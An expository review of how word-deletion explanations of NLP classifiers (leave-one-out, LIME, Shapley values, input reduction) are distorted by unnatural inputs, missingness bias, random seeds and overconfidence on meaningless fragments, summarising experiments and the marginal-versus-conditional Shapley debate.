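Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, tested whether deleting a whole sentence leaves the text more normal than deleting scattered words. They made two altered copies of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, one missing a random sentence and the other missing the same number of random words. They ran all the texts through BERT and compared the final vectors of the classification token.

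The distances were measured with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the vectors in one collection must move to match those in another under the most efficient pairing. The distance from the original texts was 8.6 with words removed and 4.1 with a sentence removed. Both copies had lost the same amount of text, so the difference comes from which words were missing. But the passages in this dataset average about 138 words and five sentences, so a typical copy was missing around 27 words. The 8.6 figure is therefore more relevant to LIME, which removes many words at once, than to leave-one-out, which removes one.

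In a second experiment with smaller changes, Rychener and colleagues trained a separate program to tell original texts from altered ones using only their vectors. It was much better at detecting five missing words than one missing sentence. With most language models, it detected missing sentences little better than by guessing. This held for Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, Reddit comments and newspaper articles. With RoBERTa's vectors, however, the program could still detect missing sentences, though less easily than missing words.

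A detectable difference may not change the predicted label, so measuring accuracy is also useful. Pham and colleagues measured the accuracy of BERT classifiers on three datasets after deleting either one token or, as LIME does, about half the tokens.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on full texts | Loss with one token deleted | Loss on LIME's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 87.83% | 3.52 points | 16.38 points |
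| e-SNLI | 24 | 90.92% | 4.92 points | 25.74 points |
| MultiRC | 299 | 69.10% | 1.10 points | 17.85 points |

Pham and colleagues conclude that single deletions are not unnatural enough to do much harm. LIME's samples do more harm. On MultiRC, a task with two possible labels, they reduce the classifier's accuracy to about 51 percent, so its output on these samples is a poor guide to the correct answer.

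Part of each loss is legitimate, because removing "not" may change a text's correct label. When Pham and colleagues replaced the token with a likely alternative, the loss on e-SNLI was 4.86 points, almost the same as for deletion. This suggests that broken grammar caused little of the loss there. On SST, the loss fell from 3.52 points with deletion to 2.20 with replacement, so grammar may matter more. But the likely alternative is often the original word, which would also reduce the loss.

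Accuracy is also a coarse measure for judging leave-one-out. If deleting a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy doesn't change because the prediction is still correct, but the word's score is 0.35. A small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't rule out large distortions in the scores.

### Missingness bias

Erasing words can also push a classifier towards a particular label. This is an example of missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by how missing features are represented. In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan makes a classifier predict "healthy" more often, even when the tumour is still visible.

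To measure the bias, they compare how often the classifier predicts each label on clean inputs and on ablated ones (inputs with some features erased):

missingness bias = Σ q(c) × ln[q(c) / p(c)]

Here p(c) is the share of clean inputs that receive label c, q(c) is the share of ablated inputs that receive it, and the sum runs over all labels. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a classifier labels 50 percent of a set of reviews negative, and 80 percent of them negative after random words are erased, the bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the proportions stay the same, the bias is 0.

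The bias can be 0 even when many individual predictions have changed. Suppose the classifier labels 50 reviews positive and 50 negative. After the erasure, 20 labels switch from positive to negative and 20 switch from negative to positive. The totals are still 50 and 50, so the bias is 0, although 40 of the 100 labels have changed.

A large missingness bias isn't always a mistake either. If half the words in an SNLI pair are missing, it is often impossible to tell whether the premise entails or contradicts the hypothesis. A careful person would choose "neither" more often, which would also count as bias. The measure is most useful when the erased features shouldn't affect the answer, as in the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues also found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing, so their correction works better when fitted separately for each amount.

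### Whether models register broken grammar

Older experiments suggest that classifiers often stay confident when a text stops making sense, so we can't rely on their probabilities to reveal bad erasures. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, altered texts in nine ways meant to make them meaningless and gave them to RoBERTa classifiers. One alteration, which is close to erasure, deletes the half of the tokens with the lowest importance scores. It turned one negative review into "a–n won do to franchise," which the classifier still labelled negative with a probability of 0.9996. Across SST-2, the label stayed the same for 82.5 percent of the texts shortened this way, while human annotators judged about 86 percent of a sample of such texts incomprehensible.

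This test keeps the words that matter most to the classifier, so it is not surprising that the label often stays the same. Shuffling is a cleaner test of grammar because it keeps all the words. In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues made 100 shuffled versions of each sentence pair from MNLI, a collection similar to SNLI, with no word left in its original place. For pairs that a version of RoBERTa originally got right, 70.7 percent of the shuffled versions still received the correct label. The model also gave the correct label to at least one version of 98.7 percent of all pairs, but this is weaker evidence because guessing among three labels 100 times would almost always succeed at least once.

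If a classifier largely ignores word order, a grammatical error may not affect it much, and a leave-one-out score would then mostly reflect the missing word. But its confidence can't be used to tell when the text has become meaningless. Sensitivity to word order also depends on the task. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023), a BERT model trained to judge grammar accepted only 185 of 967 sentences whose three-word chunks were in the wrong order.

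Newer language models encode grammar internally. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences and damaged copies of them by deleting one to five tokens, inserting random ones or shuffling a short stretch. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on a language model's internal vectors to tell the originals from the damaged copies. On separate grammar tests, the probe did better than the model's sentence probabilities. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found similar information in all 25 models it examined. Probes succeeded on 13.4 percent of the grammar datasets for the smallest model (14 million parameters) and on 94 percent for one with 14 billion.

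This information doesn't necessarily affect the model's answers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly different models represent the same sentences. Scrambling the words for one model reduced the similarity from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing reduced it only to 0.44. The effect of scrambling was small in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network. But *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that models could still extract most answers to competition mathematics problems from written reasoning after its words were shuffled. Performance was between 62 and 90 percent, compared with less than 3 percent when random words replaced the originals.

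A low probability from a language model doesn't reliably show that a text is ungrammatical either. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compared ungrammatical sentences with grammatical ones that were odd in meaning. The models consistently assigned lower probabilities to the odd sentences. A developer who discards the least probable texts after an erasure could therefore throw out strange but grammatical sentences and keep ungrammatical ones.

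## Whether unusual inputs make the explanation wrong

Leave-one-out scores depend on the classifier's outputs for shortened texts, and training may never have corrected those outputs. In the earlier example, erasing "dull" from "The film was painfully dull" lowers the probability of the negative label from 0.95 to 0.40. Suppose we train the classifier again on the same reviews with a different random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The second classifier also gives the full sentence 0.95, but it gives "The film was painfully" 0.75, so "dull" now scores 0.20 instead of 0.55.

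Some researchers think a score that depends on the seed in this way is misleading. Others think both scores are correct because the two classifiers behave differently.

### The argument that the scores mislead

Hase and colleagues argue that explanations based on unusual inputs are "socially misaligned". They take the term from Jacovi and Goldberg and use it for explanations that give people a different kind of information than they expect. For example, people may assume that highlighted words led to a decision, when the system picked the words after making the decision.

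The score for a word such as "dull" depends partly on the classifier's output for the text without that word. If no training text resembles this shortened text, the training data had little influence on that output. The output depends instead on the random seed, on settings such as the learning rate, and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies it has before it learns the task. Someone who sees a high score for "dull" will probably assume that the classifier learned from its training data to treat the word as evidence for the negative label, so the explanation misleads them to the extent that these other factors affect the score.

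Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary, in which every input is a single word. Replacing the word with a mask token always leaves a mask token on its own, an input that never appears in the training data. Suppose the classifier gives "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive. The word's importance score is then 0.68 if the classifier gives the mask token 0.30, but 0.08 if it gives the mask token 0.90. Nothing in the dictionary favours either probability for the mask token.

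Hase and colleagues don't accept the older objection that it is impossible to tell whether missing information or unusual input caused the output to change. They argue that, for a given classifier, replacing the words clearly caused the change. A classifier trained on inputs with replaced words might have responded differently, but it would be a different classifier. They object instead that people misunderstand the score, even if it describes the classifier accurately.

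### How much the random seed matters

If this argument is right, classifiers with different seeds should agree on ordinary texts and disagree more on unusual ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. Accuracy on new MNLI pairs ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and two classifiers agreed on 93.1 percent of the labels on average. Accuracy varied much more on one type of pair in HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In these pairs, the subject and object trade places, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

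These sentences are grammatical, so repairing the grammar after an erasure won't necessarily make the output reliable. But unusual inputs don't always cause this much variation, since the classifiers were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. Seeds can also matter on ordinary inputs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The estimated standard deviation of the error rate was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

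In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of the layers on top of a pre-trained network. They compared the explanations for texts that both classifiers labeled the same way, taking the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens according to each classifier and dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.65 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing many different sets of tokens. For comparison, two lists of ten tokens with eight in common would score 0.67.

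Unusual inputs can't be the only cause of this disagreement. A method that uses only the gradient at the original text, and never runs the classifier on a shortened one, averaged 0.68. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as another cause. If several words praise a film, two classifiers can rely on different ones and still predict the same label. Training also had a large effect on the KernelSHAP scores. The average fell to 0.29 when Zafar and colleagues compared a trained classifier with one whose top layers still had random weights.

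How consistent explanations are across similar models also depends on the explanation method. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared explanations of ten BERT models with different starting weights. ALTI, a method that tracks how information from different tokens mixes in each layer, gave more consistent explanations than gradient methods. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens. In one comparison, two nearly equivalent classifiers had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53 percent of cases, although exact matches are more likely when there are fewer items to rank.

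Hase and colleagues used ten seeds for most of their experiments, but they didn't separately measure how much the explanations varied between seeds. Their main evidence compares ordinary classifiers with ones they also trained on texts with most of the words erased. This extra training lowered accuracy on full texts by only about 0.7 points on average, but it had a large effect on two common tests of explanations:

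- **Comprehensiveness** measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the words selected by an explanation are missing. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, it fell by 55.78 points for ordinary classifiers and 31.62 for those with the extra training.
- **Sufficiency** measures how far confidence falls when only the selected words remain. On SNLI, it rose by 1.54 points for ordinary classifiers and fell by 15.38 for the others.

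In both cases, a random search tried many sets of words and kept the one with the best result. Hase and colleagues conclude that unusual inputs make it easier to find words that push the confidence close to 0 or 1. But the extra training may also have changed which words the classifiers rely on, so we can't attribute the whole gap to unusual inputs. The tests also removed up to 95 percent of the tokens, so we can learn little from them about removing a single word.

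### The argument that the scores are correct

A classifier gives an output for every possible input, and its output for the ungrammatical text "The film was painfully" is as much a fact about it as its output for a normal review. If two classifiers respond differently to that text, accurate explanations of them should differ too. Replacing the text with a natural sentence can also introduce an error, because the replacement depends on which words usually occur together, and the classifier may not use those patterns.

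Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this argument about Shapley values. Calculating these for tabular data requires averaging over possible values of the removed features. A conditional average uses only values that are realistic given the remaining features. A marginal average ignores the remaining features, so it may include impossible combinations, such as a six-year-old with a driving licence.

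Janzing and colleagues prefer marginal averages because observing a feature is different from setting it. If we observe "Sherlock" in a text, we can infer that the text probably also contains "Holmes", but we can't infer anything about the other words if we insert "Sherlock" ourselves. They argue that to explain a program's output, we should ask what happens when we set its inputs. For that, we only need to know that the inputs cause the output, not why the features occur together. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, used marginal averages as an approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right method and that attempts to "improve" it were a mistake.

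Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They argue that testing a model on unrealistic inputs isn't a controlled study of how it works, because training didn't constrain its behaviour on them. They also warn that someone can shape a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to mislead explanation methods.

In one experiment, each data point had 20 features that normally had similar values. In the outliers, the first five features had the opposite value. The model detected the outliers with 100 percent accuracy, so the researchers expected those five features to get the highest scores. With marginal averages, they didn't for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. This was mainly because combining features from different data points created new outliers,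 which changed the model's output. Conditional averages failed much less often.

Erasing a word could cause a similar error if a classifier treats broken grammar as evidence for a label. But Frye and colleagues judge the explanations against the process that generated their data, which isn't necessarily how the model detects outliers. They also show that as a model's predicted label probabilities approach the true ones, the conditional scores come to depend only on the data. This makes the scores useful for studying the data, but they can't distinguish between two such models that work differently inside.

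### A two-word example

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a film description is about a detective. It gives a probability of 1 if the description contains "Holmes" and 0 otherwise, so the word "Sherlock" has no effect on its output. Half the descriptions in the data contain "Sherlock Holmes", and neither word appears without the other. Janzing and colleagues use a more abstract example with the same numbers.

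To calculate Shapley values for a description with both words, we need the expected output when we know only some of the words. If we know neither word, it is 0.5. If we know that "Holmes" is present, it is 1. If we know only that "Sherlock" is present, the conditional average is 1, because "Holmes" must be there too. The marginal average is 0.5, because "Holmes" is still present only half the time in that calculation.

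The score for "Sherlock" is the average of its contribution when we add it first and when we add it after "Holmes":

- Conditional: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25
- Marginal: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

Janzing and colleagues consider 0 correct because adding or removing "Sherlock" doesn't change the output, whatever the other words are. Frye and colleagues consider 0.25 reasonable because "Sherlock" carries the same information as "Holmes" in every real description. A classifier that used only "Sherlock" would give the same outputs as this one on all real descriptions, so they think it should get the same explanation.

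Training can't determine which of these classifiers we get, because both fit the data perfectly. So do a classifier that needs either word and one that needs both. The scores for "Holmes" and "Sherlock", in that order, would be:

| What the classifier requires | LOO with deletion | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Holmes" | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| "Sherlock" | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
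| Either word | 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Both words | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

LOO distinguishes between all four classifiers, a distinction someone needs to predict how one of them will respond to a description that mentions only "Holmes". But if the random seed determined which classifier we got, we can infer little from the LOO scores about what it learned from the data. The conditional scores don't depend on the seed, but they don't distinguish between the classifiers either. LOO with only realistic replacements, which is the idea behind input marginalization, would give both words 0 in every row, because the only realistic replacement for each word is the word itself.

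### What the disagreement is about

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on why someone wants the explanation. A person who has been refused a loan needs to know which changes would affect the lender's model. To test this, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed up to ten of each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much more when the features were ranked by marginal values than by conditional ones, which give some of the credit to features the model doesn't use. The test somewhat favours marginal values, because it also changes features without adjusting correlated ones.

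A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response may not care which of several correlated genes a particular model used. In a test with 1,000 genes, of which 40 determined a simulated response, conditional scores identified more of the 40 than marginal scores did. Conditional scores can also help detect bias when a model uses other features as substitutes for a sensitive one. Still, Chen and colleagues think marginal scores are best for most uses, because the aim is usually to explain the model.

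*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes choosing between marginal and conditional scores based on what causes the correlation. The causal scores equal the marginal ones if two features have a common cause, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other. "Sherlock" and "Holmes" presumably occur together because the writer wanted to name the character, which is a common cause, so "Sherlock" would score 0. Specifying the causes behind every word in a review is much harder. Researchers still haven't settled the question, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy and calculates both versions.

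For text classifiers, this dispute matters more in practice the further a deletion moves the input from texts they classify reliably. Removing "painfully" from "The film was painfully dull" leaves an ordinary sentence, so both sides can accept the resulting score. Removing "dull" leaves a fragment, and the output may depend much more on the random seed. Pham and colleagues measured only small losses of accuracy after single deletions, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

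None of these experiments measured how much LOO scores vary between random seeds. A developer can check this by training several classifiers with different seeds and comparing their outputs on the full and shortened texts. If the outputs agree on the full text but vary widely on the shortened one, each score may still be accurate for its own classifier, but it is weak evidence of what that classifier learned about the word from the training data.

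## Removing the least important words until nothing sensible is left

We can also check importance scores by acting on them. If a model barely depends on a word, removing it should leave the prediction unchanged, and the words left after many such removals should be the ones that matter. Feng and colleagues tested this with a procedure called input reduction:

1. Score each word with leave-one-out or its gradient shortcut.
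2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. If the prediction stays the same, score the remaining words again and remove the next one.
4. If the prediction changes, put the last word back and stop.

The experiments used three neural networks from before BERT: one for SQuAD, one for SNLI and one for VQA, a dataset of questions about images. They shortened only the question or, for SNLI, the hypothesis. On SQuAD, the model had to keep selecting exactly the same stretch of the passage. The passage has to stay whole because if we removed everything but the answer, the model would have nothing else to select.

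Always removing the lowest-scoring word may not produce the shortest text, because a different early removal may allow more removals later. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several shortened versions at once. At each step it considers removing any of the five lowest-scoring words, or fewer as the text gets shorter. With beam search, the average length fell to 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA.

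The remaining words were often useless to a reader. In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla money to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still selected "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "dancing", and the model still predicted a contradiction, with a probability of 0.706, although "dancing" matches the premise.

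Another SQuAD example shows where a question stops making sense. In the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The table gives the model's confidence in where the correct answer, "Stanford University", starts and ends.

| Question | Start | End | Next word removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
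| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

The first removal makes the question unanswerable, because nobody can tell which team it is about. The model's confidence stays near 0.9 for five more versions and falls only when "Where" is removed, though the model still selects the same answer.

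### Whether people can answer the shortened questions

Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the shortened versions to another. The model answered both versions of every example correctly, since input reduction never changes its prediction. They also showed workers each original with two shortened versions of the same length, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random, and asked which of the two they preferred.

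| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred input reduction to random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The others are percentages.

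People did much worse on the shortened versions of most tasks. The exception was SNLI pairs whose correct label is "neither", where accuracy fell by less than three points, presumably because "neither" is the natural answer when a hypothesis means nothing. Choosing "neither" for such hypotheses could also explain why people's accuracy on entailment pairs fell below the 33 percent expected from guessing.

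Feng and colleagues describe the preferences as almost fifty-fifty and conclude that the shortened texts look nearly random to people. That fits the SQuAD and SNLI results reasonably well, but on VQA workers chose input reduction 61.6 percent of the time, so the words it kept probably made somewhat more sense than random ones.

### Overconfidence on meaningless text

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability, but the training data contains no meaningless texts, so the model never learns to lower its confidence on them. The researchers compare the shortened texts to "rubbish examples" in image classification, such as pure noise that a network confidently labels as an object.

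Stopping training sooner wouldn't solve the model's overconfidence. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data, and the early versions gave similar results. They were testing a common explanation for overconfidence, which is that a model trained for too long pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without becoming more accurate.

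Removing "Broncos" barely changes the model's confidence, so leave-one-out gives the word a score near zero, even though the question clearly depends on the team. Feng and colleagues argue that the explanation is right and the model is at fault, because it does not use the team's name here. A developer who noticed the low score could ask about the Panthers instead and see whether the model still selects Stanford.

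Leave-one-out can only reveal a fault that appears after a single word is removed. If a model's confidence becomes unreasonable only after three or four words are gone, the scores for the full text may look sensible. Feng and colleagues also found a separate problem, that the scores of the remaining words can shift sharply as words are removed.

Larger pre-trained models have the same weakness. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, applied input reduction to BERT and XLNet on six question-answering datasets. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet. In 85 percent of cases, BERT was more confident with the shortened question than with the original.

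Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence against the overconfidence explanation, because earlier research had found that the confidence of pre-trained models matches their accuracy better. But that research tested models on ordinary questions and sentences from unfamiliar sources. A model's confidence can match its accuracy on those and still be far too high on an input like "did".

The search also contributes to the effect, because a ten-word question has more than a thousand possible shortened versions and input reduction looks for one that keeps the answer. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed words at random to shorten SQuAD questions to the same lengths, BERT's F1 score fell from 87.7 to 26.4. The model's answer therefore depends on which words remain, and we need to explain why certain words are enough.

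### Shortcuts in the data

The remaining words may be enough because they carry real statistical clues. People wrote the hypotheses in SNLI on request, and their habits left patterns that let a model predict many labels without the premise. Similarly, a question-answering model could learn to look for a place name near a form of "practice" when a question contains "where" and "practice". This would lead it to Stanford without "Broncos", and could explain why its confidence fell only after "Where" was gone.

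Feng and colleagues acknowledge these patterns but consider poor uncertainty estimates the main cause. They point out that they trained their models on full inputs and shortened the texts only afterwards. But a model can learn shortcuts from full inputs too. Their results also suggest that different models respond to the same clues. When they gave 50 shortened SNLI inputs per label to a second model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3 percent of the time.

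Research on images supports the shortcut explanation more directly. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes classifiers that stay confident when 95 percent of an image is hidden and people can't recognise anything in the rest. Pixels from the image borders were enough to train a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and to test it successfully. These patterns predict the labels in these datasets, even though they look like nonsense.

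Longpre and colleagues tested whether the clues are quirks of a single dataset. They first trained BERT with different random seeds and compared the shortened questions. The average overlap, by the measure that Zafar and colleagues used, was 57.1 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for random shortening. They then trained models on one dataset and tested them on questions that a model trained on another dataset had shortened. On average, the models' F1 scores on these questions were 46.6 percent of the way from their scores on randomly shortened questions to their scores on full ones.

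They conclude that quirks of individual datasets don't explain the results, and that the remaining words may carry useful information that people don't recognise. The datasets may also share shortcuts. For example, "who" usually asks for a person in any of them, and a passage may name only one, so that word alone could be enough to find the answer.

### Training models to be uncertain about fragments

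Feng and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training their models further. They ran input reduction on the whole training set and collected the shortened texts. They then trained each model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum covers the ordinary examples x and rewards a high probability for the correct label y. The second covers the shortened texts x̃ and rewards high entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. With two labels, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06, while 0.5 and 0.5 have the maximum of 0.69. The weight of the second sum, λ, was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI.

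This is called entropy regularization, and it barely affected accuracy on ordinary examples. Accuracy rose from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD and changed by less than 0.1 points on SNLI and VQA. Input reduction now stopped sooner. The average number of words left rose from 2.27 to 4.97 for SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 for SNLI, and from 2.30 to 2.87 for VQA. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52.

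People also did better on the new shortened texts. Their SQuAD score rose from 31.72 to 51.61 and their VQA accuracy from 40.60 to 51.85. The gains on SNLI were smaller, and accuracy on the "neither" pairs fell from 52.66 to 50.50. Some of the improvement must come from having more words to read. But on SQuAD, workers preferred the input reduction version to a randomly shortened version of the same length 62.75 percent of the time, up from 53.70.

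As a control, Feng and colleagues trained models to be uncertain about texts shortened at random to the same lengths. This improved neither accuracy on ordinary examples nor the length at which input reduction stopped. The training apparently helps only when it uses the fragments that make the models overconfident.

The repair may also remove something useful. Longpre and colleagues trained BERT with a similar entropy term and tested it on 12 datasets. The F1 score fell by only 0.2 points on the kind of data the model had trained on, but by an average of 2.7 points on other datasets. The drop on other datasets ranged from 0.6 points for models trained on one dataset to 5.9 for those trained on another. If the fragments contained only misleading clues, we would expect training against them to help on unfamiliar data.

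Entropy regularization also produces a different model, so a sensible explanation of the new model doesn't explain the old one's predictions. This is one reason later researchers tried recalibrating a classifier's outputs instead.

### What an unchanged label shows

A fragment can get the same label as the full text without being the reason for that label. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "not bad at all" positive because it has learned what "not bad" means. It also labels "at all" positive, because it must output some label and its scores lean slightly positive when there is no evidence. Input reduction could end with "at all", or with an empty input, although neither word led to the original prediction.

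Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, propose a method that avoids this particular mistake. They look for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of words that keep the model's output above a chosen threshold when everything else is hidden. The search works as follows:

1. Hide the least important word, score the remaining words again, and continue until every word is hidden.
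2. Bring the words back in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the output reaches the threshold. These words form the first subset.
3. Hide that subset in the original text and search the remaining words for another one.
4. Stop when the remaining words can't reach the threshold.

Unlike input reduction, the search continues after the output falls below the threshold, because hiding more words sometimes raises the output again. If the output is above the threshold even with every word hidden, the method returns nothing. Carter and colleagues argue that such a prediction is a kind of default, so no particular words explain it.

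The method also handles the two invented classifiers that caused trouble for leave-one-out. With a threshold of 0.8, it returns "brilliant" and "superb" as two separate subsets, because either word is enough to make the review positive. It returns "not good" as a single subset, because the negative label needs both words.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, using an LSTM that predicts ratings for aroma and other qualities. In one review with a high predicted aroma rating, the method found three separate subsets. They also trained a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, and many of its subsets were readable, such as "smell amazing wonderful". Others revealed a weakness in the network, such as "delicious", which was enough on its own for a high aroma rating although it describes taste. The subsets from one network were typically not enough for the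 other, so the two networks relied on different evidence.

These subsets seem more sensible than "did", but the method doesn't prevent nonsense. It hides a word by replacing its vector with an average one, which is also unlike anything in the training data. If a model gives a meaningless fragment a confidence of 0.91, a threshold of 0.9 won't exclude it. The sufficiency test that Hase and colleagues used has the same weakness.

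### Why some datasets rule out sufficient explanations

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which part of a text is a sufficient explanation only if every text containing it gets the same label. If a dataset contains both "great", labelled positive, and "not great", labelled negative, then no part of "great" can be a sufficient explanation, because all of it also appears in "not great". Repairing the grammar wouldn't help here, because both texts are already natural.

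They prove that sufficient explanations exist for every text in a dataset only if no text appears inside another text with a different label. Nine of the ten datasets they examined fail this condition. SST-2 is the only one in ordinary language, and the others contain molecules, proteins and peptides. In SST-2, 21 percent of the texts appear inside another text with the opposite label. Removing all these conflicts would require changing 44 percent of the labels.

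The SST-2 figures are high partly because this version of the dataset includes phrases taken from longer sentences. A collection of complete reviews would have far fewer such overlaps. Weinbauer and colleagues consider only unbroken stretches of text. Allowing scattered words, as input reduction does, could add conflicts but not remove any.

A weaker requirement, called deletion sufficiency, is only that the label stays the same as we delete words outside the explanation from the original text. Such an explanation always exists, because the whole text qualifies, but it can be empty. Suppose a filter labels a message as spam only if it contains "lottery". A legitimate message keeps its label whichever words we delete, so the empty explanation meets the requirement, but we learn nothing from it about how the filter works.

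### Shortened prompts for newer language models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat input reduction on a current language model. The closest experiments shorten prompts for other purposes.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened the worked examples in a prompt that asks a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They used delta debugging, a software testing method that removes large pieces first and then smaller ones, and kept each removal only if the formulas for two test requests stayed the same. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they removed 65.3 percent of the characters on average. The models mostly needed the labels and formulas, not the ordinary sentences. This result is much less strange than a reduction to "did", since the formulas show what the output should look like. But the shortened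 examples might fail on other requests, since they were tested on only two.

Shortening a prompt can even improve performance. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, cut an instruction for arithmetic problems to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and accuracy rose from 81.5 to 86.7 percent. They also found that existing attribution methods couldn't reliably identify which words to remove, so they searched by testing many shortened prompts. Their goal was better performance across a whole task, whereas the goal of input reduction is to preserve a single prediction.

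Removing words by grammatical type has a very different effect from input reduction. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, tested this on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even removing words such as "the", "of" and "should" from questions lowered accuracy, and keeping only nouns and numbers lowered it much further. Input reduction might still find very short questions that keep the original answer, because it chooses each removal by checking the model's output.

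## Checking whether an explanation survives the removal of an unimportant word

Input reduction rescores the remaining words after each removal, so it also shows how the explanation changes as the text gets shorter. Feng and colleagues give an example from SQuAD, with a passage about a QuickBooks contest in which Death Wish Coffee beat nine other contenders to a free advertisement. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After they removed "contest", leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word and "QuickBooks" the least. When they then removed "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important word.

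Feng and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of sensitivity. First-order sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the input changes slightly, and second-order sensitivity is how much the explanation changes. For "QuickBooks", the first was low and the second was high. They also argue that a heatmap (a text with its important words highlighted) suggests the model adds up a weighted contribution from each word. Some simple networks do this, but most combine words in more complicated ways, so the heatmap can mislead.

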